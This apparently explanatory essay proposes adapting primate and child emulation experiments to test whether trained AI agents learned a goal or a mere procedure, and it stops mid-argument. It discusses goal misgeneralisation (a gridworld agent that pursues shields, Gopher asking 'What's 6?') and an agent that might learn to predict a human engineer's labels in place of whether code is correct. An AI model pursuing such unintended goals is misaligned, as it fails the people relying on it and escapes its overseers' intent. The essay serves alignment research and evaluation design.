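# Testing whether AI systems learned a goal or only a procedure, using emulation experiments from primate research

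## What it means to copy a goal or a procedure

Emulation experiments come from research on how animals and children learn by watching others, called social learning. An ape that sees a companion rake in food with a stick may then do the same. It may have copied the companion's movements, learned only that sticks can bring food closer, or understood the companion's goal. Since the late 1980s, primatologists and child psychologists have designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities, often by hiding part of what the learner would normally see.

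AI researchers face a similar question about trained agents, which are programs that act in a real or simulated environment. An agent that does well in training may have learned to bring about the result its designers wanted, or it may have learned a routine that happened to produce that result in every training case. The difference shows only when circumstances change. Researchers have run few of the experimental designs from primate research on AI systems, so their use for AI is still mostly a proposal.

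### A room with two switches

An imaginary room is divided by a wall with a shut door. On the near side are two switches and a red block, and on the far side is a pad on the floor. The live switch opens the door. The dead switch can be pressed but isn't connected to anything. A demonstrator presses the dead switch, presses the live switch, picks up the block, carries it through the doorway and sets it on the pad. A learner watches and then gets the room to itself, with the door shut again and the block back where it started. Anything an ape, a child or an AI agent does in this room is hypothetical.

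If the learner presses both switches in the same order and carries the block in the same way, it seems to be imitating, which means copying the demonstrator's actions. If it ignores the dead switch, opens the door with an elbow and kicks the block onto the pad, it is emulating, which means reproducing the result of a demonstration, or using what the demonstration showed about objects, without copying the actions. A learner that would keep pressing both switches even with the door already open has acquired a procedure, a sequence of actions that it repeats whether or not the sequence still achieves the result.

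Goal inference means working out what state of the world the demonstrator was trying to bring about. The obvious guess is that the demonstrator wanted the block on the pad, but they may have wanted to clear the near side, or to put some weight on the pad, in which case a chair would have worked just as well. Watching once isn't enough to tell which. A learner can also put the block on the pad without inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

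According to Heyes (2021), in *Imitation*, most specialists now use "imitation" only for copying the form of a body movement, meaning how parts of the body move relative to one another. By that standard, a learner that presses the dead switch may not be imitating, because it may be reproducing the movement of the switch rather than that of the hand. Pressing the switch with an elbow because the demonstrator used an elbow would be better evidence of imitation. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* similarly criticizes studies of useless steps for recording whether learners copy the steps while paying little attention to whether the copying is imitation or emulation. The problem can be worse for AI agents. If a simulated agent has no limbs and only a single "press" command, there may be no difference between copying the press and copying what the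 switch did.

### How emulation got its meaning

The child psychologist David Wood introduced the term "emulation" in the late 1980s for children who reach the same end as a demonstrator by their own means. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studied both apes and children, used it in 1990 to explain a 1987 chimpanzee experiment. Chimpanzees that had watched another chimpanzee rake in food with a stick took up raking more often than chimpanzees that had not. But they did not learn the two-step technique that the demonstrator used when the food was in an awkward spot. They had evidently learned from watching that the stick could be used to get the food.

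Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural learning*, made this part of a general theory. In one of their examples, an infant who sees an adult open a jar and then opens it in its own way has learned that the jar opens, but hasn't necessarily learned anything about the adult's goal. An infant who twists the lid as its mother did, but without applying pressure because it doesn't know the point is to open the jar, is only mimicking. They used the term "imitative learning" only for reproducing the adult's method with some understanding of the intention behind it. They interpreted the evidence as showing that chimpanzees emulate and human children imitate, though chimpanzees raised by people imitate much better than other chimpanzees do.

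Tomasello and his co-authors considered emulation a shallower achievement than copying steps, because it can happen without any thought of what the demonstrator was trying to do. Readers who come to this from AI may expect the opposite ranking, with a grasp of the result above the copying of steps. But an agent that recreates a result by a new route has shown only that it isn't limited to the demonstrator's procedure, not that it understood anyone's goal.

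### Four kinds of emulation

Later researchers distinguished several kinds of emulation. *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects* (Huang and Charman, 2005) describes four, building on distinctions by the primatologist Andrew Whiten and his colleagues.

In end-state emulation, seeing a result prompts the observer to produce the same result, without relating it to anything the demonstrator wanted. This is enough to explain why a learner that finds the block on the pad later puts it back there.

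In object movement re-enactment, the observer sees objects move in a way that leads to a striking outcome, then makes them move the same way. Such a learner may well press the dead switch, since it moved too.

Affordance learning means learning what objects can do and how they affect one another. An affordance is a use that an object offers, such as opening the door with the live switch. A learner could gain this knowledge from the demonstration, use it to explore the far side of the room, and never touch the block.

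In goal emulation, the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator and devises its own way of reaching it.

Only goal emulation requires the learner to understand a goal. If hidden strings, rather than a demonstrator, pull down the switches and drag the block through the doorway, the learner can still see where the block ended up, how everything moved, and that the door opened just after the live switch went down. That is enough for end-state emulation, re-enactment and affordance learning, even though nobody is there to have a goal. The learner might still imagine somebody. Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011), in *The Ghosts in the Computer*, found that four-year-olds credited a computer with agency when it highlighted pictures by itself. But the learner doesn't need to imagine anyone to learn about the block or the door.

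The other emulators still have goals of their own. An ape that rakes in food wants the food, but it may not know what the demonstrator wanted. The difference between a learner's own goal and the goal it attributes to the demonstrator matters a good deal for AI, because an agent could understand the demonstrator's goal perfectly and still pursue something else, and the main worry is what the agent itself pursues.

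It is hard to show that a learner attributed a goal, because the goal of an action and its visible result usually coincide. A failed demonstration separates them. In 1995, the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to complete actions such as pulling apart a dumbbell-shaped toy. The infants then completed the actions as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. Since they had not been shown the result, they seem to have inferred what the adult intended. Huang and Charman doubt this, because in an earlier study with Cecilia Heyes they found that infants did as well over a 20-second turn after displays that contained no attempt.

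Many experimenters therefore settle for a weaker claim. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* classes most of its findings as compatible with "result emulation", which leaves open whether the bird attributed a goal to anyone. Zentall (2012), in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, thinks that much of what people call goal emulation is more properly called "outcome emulation". Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, describe the role of goal understanding in emulation as controversial. An observer that uses the demonstrator's strategy has not necessarily imitated it, either. The definition of end-state emulation in Bandini and Tennie (2020), *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, allows that the observer's own strategy may happen to match the demonstrator's, as it would if there were only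 one sensible way to open a door.

### Learning in training and learning within an episode

An AI agent acts on a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and numbers called weights determine how the network behaves. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a scoring rule gives it a number called reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make behavior that earned reward more likely. One could train an agent in the room for a million episodes, each a single run from reset to finish, and give it one point each time the block lands on the pad. This is learning in training, a lasting change to the weights made by rewards or examples before the test.

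An agent whose weights are frozen can still learn, in the everyday sense, by watching a demonstrator. If the network has a memory, or if its earlier observations stay available to it as a prompt does to a language model, seeing the live switch open the door can change what the agent does a moment later. This learning within an episode is lost when the episode ends unless someone stores it. It can work together with learning in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses an agent that learned in training to follow a partner around a course of coloured spheres and that, within an episode, remembers the route after the partner has gone.

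Primate tests mostly examine something like learning within an episode. The animal briefly watches a demonstration and then takes its turn, and the experimenter tries to determine what it learned from watching. The comparison is loose because an ape has no frozen weights and may permanently retain what it learned. It also has years of everyday experience before the test, whereas an AI agent has only its training.

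Goal misgeneralisation mainly concerns what an AI agent learned in training. "Running a primate test on an AI agent" could mean either of two experiments. A researcher could show a demonstration to a trained agent and see what it picks up on the spot, or train an agent on demonstrations and see what policy results. The first experiment shows how the agent's policy uses demonstrations, which is itself a product of training. An agent that only ever earned reward by tracing a demonstrator's path will probably trace paths, whatever it might be able to learn under other incentives. We would therefore learn rather little from the test about what the agent pursues without a demonstrator.

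### Goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues start from the fact that training selects a function f_θ, where θ stands for the weights, by how well it scores on the training data. Two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's inductive biases and on chance.

Suppose the pad lay in the north corner in every training episode. Then "carry the block to the pad" and "carry the block to the north corner" would earn the same reward, so the reward would not favor either policy. The reward would still be correct, because the agent received it only for doing what the designers wanted. If the reward were faulty and the agent exploited the fault, that would be specification gaming, a separate problem.

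Then somebody moves the pad to the south corner. On the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent's goal has misgeneralised if its capabilities in the new setting include those it needs for the intended goal, while its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other one. Both "capability" and "consistent" have particular meanings here:

- An agent is capable of a task in a setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. A better prompt or a little extra training would count as tuning. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional.
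- An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well, with no tuning at all.

An agent that carries the block to the empty north corner shows goal misgeneralisation if a little tuning would get it to deliver to the south. If it had only learned to steer north and would have to learn to steer south more or less from scratch, this would be a capability failure, because it could not do the task there whatever its goal. An agent that walks into the wall and stays there also shows a capability failure. An earlier definition, by Di Langosco and colleagues, required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and fail to get high reward. Requiring that the agent also be capable of the task is stricter, so an experimenter cannot diagnose goal misgeneralisation from the failed delivery alone and needs separate evidence of what the agent could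 have done.

An experiment that Shah and colleagues ran illustrates the definition. Their agent moved around a grid, where it gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not do this, and collected shields at roughly the same rate as an agent moving at random. The agent trained on 25-step episodes could still move around and gather apples well, but it pursued shields, which had never earned it a reward.

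Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a model can meet the definition without an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one. They draw on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims when that makes sense of what it does.

Defining a goal as any task that the behaviour performs well is convenient for anyone who can observe only behaviour, but it blurs the line between a goal and a procedure. Under that definition, "press both switches and walk north with the block" might qualify as a goal. Shah and colleagues ask that the task in their examples be non-trivial, which helps a bit, but one example still comes close to the line. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns,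 and the model's part was to ask for their values and then answer. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralised goal as querying the user at least once before answering. One could as easily call this a procedure, since the model repeats a step that is no longer useful, much like pressing the dead switch.

The Gopher case also complicates the contrast between the two senses of learning. The model learned from ten examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. What an agent learns within an episode can therefore misgeneralise too, so a primate-style test of a trained agent may be more directly relevant to goal misgeneralisation than the contrast suggests.

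### What each display shows

The designs differ in how much of the demonstration the learner sees. In a full demonstration, the learner sees the demonstrator do everything. In a ghost display, the switches, door and block move as they would in use, but the learner doesn't see a demonstrator moving them. An end-state display shows only the block on the pad and the open door, sometimes with the starting state for comparison.

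Experimenters use a clear and an opaque version of the same device and give a full demonstration on each. A clear version of the room would have its wiring behind glass, so the learner could see that the dead switch's wire stops short. If the learner still copied the press on that switch, it would be overimitating, which means copying steps it could see have no effect. In the opaque version, copying the press might be reasonable, because for all the learner knows, both switches matter.

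None of these displays shows a goal directly, though one with a visible demonstrator comes closest. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2010) treats actions, results and goals as separate kinds of information. Ghost displays typically lack information about goals because there is no demonstrator whose goal the observer could infer. In some "enhanced" ghost displays, another animal sits nearby without working the apparatus, but its presence probably doesn't give the observer information about a goal.

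The entries below hold for an AI agent only if its observations include the relevant facts. For example, glass over the wiring makes no difference to an agent whose only input is a list of object positions.

| Design | Actions | Object movements | Result | Causal structure | Visible demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | Yes | Yes, unless hands cover them | Yes | Depends on the apparatus | Yes |
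| Ghost display | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: the order of movements, but not what drives them | No; another animal may sit nearby |
| End-state display | No | No | Yes | Very little: at most a before and an after | No, at least while the change takes place |
| Clear apparatus | Yes | Yes, including inner parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opaque apparatus | Yes | Outer parts only | Yes | Hidden, apart from the order of events | Yes |

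## The case for telling them apart by withholding information

Ghost displays and end-state displays deliberately leave out the demonstrator's actions, so a learner can't copy them. Suppose some learners watch as hidden strings move the objects in the room, and they then deliver the block more often than learners that saw nothing. The first group must have learned something from the display other than how a demonstrator moves.

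The argument also applies to learners that saw the actions. The experimenter can prop the door open before the learner's turn, so the switches no longer matter. A learner that still presses both seems to be following a procedure, while one that walks straight through must have learned more than the procedure.

This approach is attractive because it depends on what information reached the learner, so nobody has to judge whether an ape's movements resemble the demonstrator's closely enough. Tennie and colleagues used the same logic when they showed some chimpanzees water going from a bottle into a tube, which left the chimpanzees to work out for themselves that they could spit water in. The control could be tighter still with an AI agent, since an experimenter can delete the demonstrator from the agent's input and know that it is gone.

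Each inference works in only one direction. Failure after a ghost display doesn't show that a learner depends on copying, because the learner may be unable to find an action that works. Pressing the switches with the door open doesn't show much if the learner never noticed the door. So it helps to state in advance exactly what a learner using each strategy would do.

### Two strategies in numbers

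*Modeling imitation and emulation in constrained search spaces*, by Acerbi, Tennie and Nunn, treats all social learning as a search for the best behaviour, which imitators and emulators narrow with different information. *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, by Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), contrasts two strategies it calls policy imitation and goal emulation.

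A policy imitator estimates what the demonstrator does in each situation and does the same. In its simplest form it counts:

P(action | situation) = times the demonstrator took the action there ÷ times the demonstrator was there

If the demonstrator pressed the dead switch first in nine out of ten demonstrations, the imitator presses it first 90% of the time, because it matches how often the demonstrator took each action, without using results or goals.

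A goal emulator works backwards from the actions to what the demonstrator was after, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the emulator multiplies the two numbers for each goal and rescales the products to add up to one. It then makes its own plan.

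The numbers in this calculation for the room with two switches are invented. The demonstrator has put the block on the pad, though a chair, also on the far side, would have been just as easy to put there. The emulator initially considers three goals equally likely. A demonstrator who wants the block on the pad will put it there 90% of the time, allowing for slips. One who only wants the block off the near side could drop it anywhere beyond the door, and picks the pad 10% of the time. One who wants any weight on the pad uses the block and the chair equally often, 45% each.

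| Goal | P(goal) | P(actions given goal) | Product | P(goal given actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the pad | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.62 |
| Block off the near side | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| Any weight on the pad | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0.31 |

To predict behaviour, we assume that the emulator wants whatever the demonstrator wanted. The value of an outcome is then the total probability of the goals it would satisfy. We also assume that moving an object takes effort, for which we subtract 0.4.

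Suppose we now move the pad from the north corner to the south corner. Putting the block on the pad satisfies all three goals and is worth 1, well above the cost. Leaving the block in the north corner satisfies only the second goal and is worth 0.07, so the emulator goes south. A policy imitator that has learned "carry the block to the north corner" goes north. But one that has learned "put the block on the pad" also goes south, so the test no longer distinguishes it from the emulator. The prediction for an imitator always depends on how we describe the action it copies.

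A different change, removing the block and leaving the chair, avoids most of this trouble. Putting the chair on the pad would satisfy only the third goal. That is worth 0.31, less than the effort, so the emulator leaves the chair alone. The experiment is then repeated with another learner, but the chair stays out of the room until the demonstration is over. A demonstrator who wanted any weight on the pad would now have had only the block to use, so the probability of using the block under that goal rises from 0.45 to 0.90, and the probabilities of the three goals become 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. Putting the chair on the pad is now worth 0.47, so the emulator moves it. Both learners saw the same movements and differ only in what they know the demonstrator could have done instead. That difference matters for inferring a goal but gives a policy imitator nothing new to copy.

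### Slot machines with one option missing

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) ran an experiment of this kind on people, reported in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*. Two groups of 30 adults played a game with three slot machines while in a brain scanner. Each machine paid out green, red or blue tokens, and the colours on its front showed the odds. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and that colour changed without warning. On two thirds of the trials, participants watched a partner who they knew was always told which colour was valuable. They saw which token the partner won but never whether it was worth anything, so they couldn't learn from the partner's winnings. On the remaining trials, they played for themselves.

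On every trial the computer made one of the three machines unavailable. Otherwise, someone who worked out the partner's goal and someone who copied the partner's choice would mostly pick the same machine. Levy and colleagues point out that goal emulation can lead to a different choice than copying only when the learner and the demonstrator have different options.

Levy and colleagues adapted the game into one about boats and fish. They opened each block of trials with a sequence that shows the separation clearly. Only one kind of fish is valuable. Boat A catches the valuable fish 80% of the time, boat C 20% and boat B never. The learner knows what each boat tends to catch but not which fish is valuable.

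1. A is unavailable, and the mentor picks C over B. That rules out one of the three fish.
2. C is unavailable, and the mentor picks A over B. Only one fish now fits both choices.
3. A is unavailable again, and the mentor picks C over B.
4. The learner must choose between A and C.

A goal emulator picks A, the best boat for the fish it has identified. An imitator picks C, whether it repeats the mentor's latest choice or tallies all the mentor's choices. Levy and colleagues analysed 226 people, who made the emulator's choice 62% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, this is evidence of emulation in the group but only weak evidence about any one person.

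Charpentier and colleagues relied mainly on comparing mathematical models of the whole run of choices. Their emulation model keeps a probability for each colour. After each choice by the partner, it multiplies that probability by 1 if the choice fits the colour and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales, with a small allowance for an unannounced switch. Their original imitation model ignores colours. It raises the value of a machine when the partner picks it and lowers it when the partner passes it over. An arbitration model mixes the two:

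P(choice) = ω × P(choice under emulation) + (1 − ω) × P(choice under imitation)

The weight ω changes from trial to trial according to how reliable each strategy currently seems. After seeing the first results, they added a simpler version in which imitation just means repeating the partner's most recent available choice, and ω depends only on how reliable emulation is. They scored the models by how often each predicted the choices of people whose data had played no part in fitting it:

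| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Arbitration, original imitation | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Arbitration, repeating the latest choice | 76.5% | 76.2% |

Imitation alone predicts better than emulation alone on one measure of fit, but worse on a second. Mixtures of the two predict best on both measures. The data from this game therefore don't support dividing people into imitators and emulators, since most seem to do some of each.

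The balance between emulation and imitation depends on the conditions. When the valuable colour changed often and the machines' lopsided odds made goals easy to infer, the average ω was 0.60 in the first group. When the colour was stable and the odds were closer together, it fell to 0.47. In the second group, it fell from 0.55 to 0.43. The simpler arbitration model suggests that this happens because people infer the goal when they can and copy the last thing they saw when they can't. Levy and colleagues expected people to put more effort into emulation when the rewards were ten times larger, but found no such effect.

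The later and much larger online study, *Individual differences in autism-like traits are associated with reduced goal emulation* (Wu, Oh, Tadayonnejad and colleagues, 2024), tested samples of 943 and 352 adults. People with more autism-like traits relied slightly less on emulation (a correlation of −0.12) and no less on imitation. The way the participants divided up is more useful for test design. According to the project's web page, *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), the researchers sorted them into people who emulated, people who imitated, people who did a mixture of both, and people who weren't learning from the partner at all. A test with only two possible results would have put that last group in the wrong category.

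These experiments show that withholding an option can separate the two computations, at least in adults playing a game built for the purpose. The game makes goal inference unusually easy, because participants know all three possible goals and know that the partner never errs. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, question whether the models would carry over to other settings. Participants also earn money from the same colour as the partner, so the game can't distinguish knowing someone's goal from sharing it.

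In Levy and colleagues' simulations, when the valuable fish rarely changed, the imitator that learned from many choices ended up making the same decisions as the goal emulator. The AI agent whose pad was always in the north corner during training is a similar case.

### One model for apes and children

Apes and young children can't take instructions about token odds, so their experiments are simpler and the models looser. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, built a simulated learner that scores every possible action in three ways and adds up the scores:

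Q_out = λ_B Q_B + λ_E Q_E + λ_I Q_I

Q_B is the learner's own preference, mostly for saving energy. Q_E favours the quickest way to the final state the demonstrator reached. Q_I favours whatever the demonstrator most probably intended. The three weights λ add up to one, and the learner takes the action with the highest weighted total.

Their labels can mislead anyone coming from the slot machines. Lopes and colleagues use "emulation" for the result-seeking part, Q_E, and "imitation" for the part that infers goals, Q_I. They do so because their learner allows for goals that include actions, such as "turn on the light with your head". It finds the likeliest goal with Bayes' rule, and gets P(action | goal) from a standard formula:

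P(action | goal) = e^(η × Q(action)) ÷ the sum of e^(η × Q) over all available actions

Q is how well an action serves the goal, and η is how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. If two actions score 1 and 0 and η is 2, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 0.88.

The sum runs over the *available* actions, so missing options matter here as they did with the chair. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. 69% of the infants copied the use of the head when her hands were free, compared with 21% when she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. The simulated learner shows the same pattern at any λ_I above zero. An adult with free hands has passed up the easier method, which suggests that using her head was part of her goal.

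Lopes and colleagues also simulated a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, in which a demonstrator pokes a stick into a useless hole on top of a box and then gets a reward out through a hole in the front. When the box is opaque, the simulated learner doesn't know that the front hole alone is enough, so it always copies both steps. When the box is transparent, the learner knows this, and it copies the useless step more often as λ_I rises. With a low λ_I it behaves like the chimpanzees, which tended to skip that step when they could see inside the box, and with a high λ_I it behaves like the children, who tended to copy the step either way.

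This complicates the argument for withholding information, because the learner that copies the useless step is the one paying more attention to goals. Suppose a learner knows the switch is dead but initially sees a 20% chance that the demonstrator wants it pressed for its own sake. A demonstrator with that goal would certainly press it, while one who only wanted the block delivered would press it 10% of the time. After seeing the press, the learner should raise that 20% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08), or 71%, which gives it good reason to press the switch even though it knows the switch does nothing.

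A learner can also appear to emulate when it has no interest in the result as such. In another simulation, Lopes and colleagues removed that interest by setting λ_E to zero, then gradually raised λ_I. At low values of λ_I, the learner did nothing. At higher values it switched on the light by hand, which looks like emulation, and at still higher values it used its head. The learner was compromising between following the demonstrator's intention and saving effort.

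The model shows that one mechanism with different settings can produce both patterns, so a difference between children and chimpanzees on the boxes need not mean that either lacks an ability. But it proves less than its range of results suggests. Lopes and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them to data, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't explain why children should have a higher λ_I. They also note that an automatic tendency to imitate would be enough to produce the copying.

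### Trying the tests on agents of known design

Unlike with apes and children, researchers can partly check whether such a test is right about AI systems, because they can build an agent to use a particular method. The proposal here is to calibrate each test on such agents before using it on one whose method is unknown.

Charpentier and colleagues did something similar with simulated players in their slot-machine study. They generated choices from their emulation model, their imitation model and the mixture of the two, then analyzed those choices with the same statistical method they had used on the human data. The emulation and imitation models each produced only the signature of their own strategy, while the mixture produced both.

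For agents that act in a room, one obvious candidate is a network trained by behaviour cloning, which means it learns only to predict the demonstrator's next action. A contrasting candidate would be a system that infers intent and then plans. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes one for robot arms. Given one to three demonstrations, a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, writes short programs, each describing a possible task. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would have been for that task, compared with other plans the demonstrator could have followed. A detour counts as evidence of an extra subgoal only if a more direct route was open. After several rounds of revision, the system uses the best program to make a new plan for the new scene.

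On 25 spatial tasks in a two-dimensional simulator, the system succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations. Without the planner's scores, it succeeded in 22%. On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, removing the scores cut success from 57% to 10%.

The test needs careful calibration because a system that certainly plans from inferred goals still failed in about four out of ten new scenes, sometimes because it inferred the wrong task and sometimes because it couldn't find a workable plan. Counting every failure as a sign of copying would misclassify this system. The planner would also have to be extended before it could be tested in the room with two switches, since it can pick up, move and place objects but can't press anything.

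The cloned network and Rational Inverse Reasoning differ in too many other ways to be the only pair used to calibrate the test. The cloned network learns in training, perhaps from thousands of demonstrations, while Rational Inverse Reasoning uses a handful and draws on its vision-language model's prior knowledge. A test might sort them correctly by detecting that prior knowledge. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same observations and demonstrations, and would include an agent that acts at random and some intermediate cases. In *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning*, Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues (2010) programmed a single robot with four mechanisms: imitation, emulation, mimicking and stimulus enhancement, in which a learner is merely drawn to the object its partner used. Varying the mechanism while keeping the body the same is close to what calibration requires.

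The outcome would be a pair of error rates, which would show how well the test sorts agents whose design is known. If it can't sort those, it shouldn't be trusted with any others. Suppose a test labeled as emulators 80% of the agents built to infer goals and 10% of those built to copy. If an unknown agent was equally likely to be either kind, that label would raise the chance that it infers goals from 50% to 89%. If the two rates were 45% and 30%, the label would raise the chance only to 60%, and the test would hardly be worth running.

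Passing calibration would be a minimum requirement for the test. A large network trained to copy actions might still learn to predict them by representing goals internally, so the first calibration should use copiers simple enough to inspect, such as a table of situations and actions. An agent trained by reward may also work differently from both kinds of calibration agent, in which case the error rates might not apply to it.

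## The case that behaviour alone cannot tell them apart

Calibration only makes sense if an agent either pursues a goal or repeats a procedure, and if its behaviour can show which. Sceptics doubt this because behaviour may always fit more than one explanation, any score for goal pursuit may depend on who computes it, and copying an action may itself be a goal. Some researchers therefore look for goals inside the network instead.

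### Many goals fit the same behaviour

An agent that carries the block to the empty north corner may want it there, or it may want the block on the pad and wrongly believe that the pad is in the north. Behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs, so one can often explain the same behaviour with a different goal by assuming a different belief. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment.

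Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a related problem called goal-environment ambiguity. Here the environment stays fixed and only the goal is in doubt. They represent a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A training environment is ambiguous between utility functions U and Ũ if:

for every distribution σ used in training, the policies that are optimal for U are exactly those that are optimal for Ũ

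A distribution describes how often each version of the environment occurs. The earlier example, with the pad always in the north corner during training, fits this definition if U is 1 when the block ends up on the pad and Ũ is 1 when it ends up in the north corner. Once somebody moves the pad south, any policy that is optimal for Ũ scores zero on U.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that reliably favour the intended goal. It concerns what training can guarantee, so it doesn't show that a test after training would fail.

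The definition covers fewer cases than the sceptics' general complaint. Suppose an agent only wants the block somewhere beyond the door, but happens to put it on the pad every time. Its behaviour fits both that goal and the intended one. The environment still doesn't count as ambiguous between them, because dropping the block elsewhere beyond the door would be optimal for the agent's goal but not for the intended one.

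The best reply is that behaviour is ambiguous only on the training distributions, and an experimenter can test the system on a different one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. But the result requires an agent that observes its whole environment, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, which Arghal and colleagues think is unlikely for agents built on language models.

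Without those assumptions, each test rules out only some of the rival explanations. If the agent follows the pad south, it doesn't simply want the block in the north corner, but it could still have the goal "block on the pad, unless the pad is in the middle of the room". Behaviour in the two corners doesn't exclude that goal, though I don't think it deserves much attention unless something in training could have produced it.

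Tests that distinguish between two explanations of the same behaviour are sometimes hard to set up. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot, so the tester has to know of a fault that the engineer would miss. One possible test, which Friedl and colleagues did not run, would be to plant a subtle fault in working code and see whether the agent reports it when the engineer doesn't.

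### A score for goal pursuit

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Roughly, it measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming the agent pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

To compute it, the analyst first chooses which decisions to examine and writes down a utility function. For each level of success that an agent could reach, the analyst then constructs the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. This allows for agents that pursue a goal clumsily. The score for a single decision comes from whichever of these policies best predicts the agent:

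MEG = average log P(agent's action) under the best-predicting policy − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse whose cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

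The choice of variables matters more for telling goals from procedures. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the analyst allows a wide enough range of utility functions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. An agent that mindlessly presses both switches would therefore score as fully pursuing the goal of pressing them. That apparent goal disappears if the analyst considers only utility functions over where the block ends up.

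Even with actions excluded, the best-fitting goal may not be the right one. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid and widened the target area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell as the target got easier to reach, since reaching it became weaker evidence that the policy was aimed at it. The best-fitting utility function kept a higher score, because the optimal policy went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if it was aimed only at those.

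Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score measures how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. Since no action can get it any cheese, wandering aimlessly works as well as any other strategy. They present this as a case where the definition is too permissive, though they concede in a footnote that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero here. Zero is still an odd score for a hungry mouse that searches every corner, because a mouse with no interest in cheese would get the same score.

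They also object that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now. Adding another condition to the description always gives a new goal that fits almost the same behaviour. In the room, the agent might want any block on the pad, or only a red one.

These are good objections to treating a score from one setting as a fact about the agent. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they say MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. But the objections are weaker against a comparison, because the two mice will behave differently if someone puts cheese back in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and testing that would be a good experiment.

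The same score can even distinguish goals that it cannot distinguish in training. For example, one agent in the room might always take the block to the pad, and another might always take it to the north corner. The calculation below treats the choice between north and south as the only decision. In the test, the pad is in each corner half the time.

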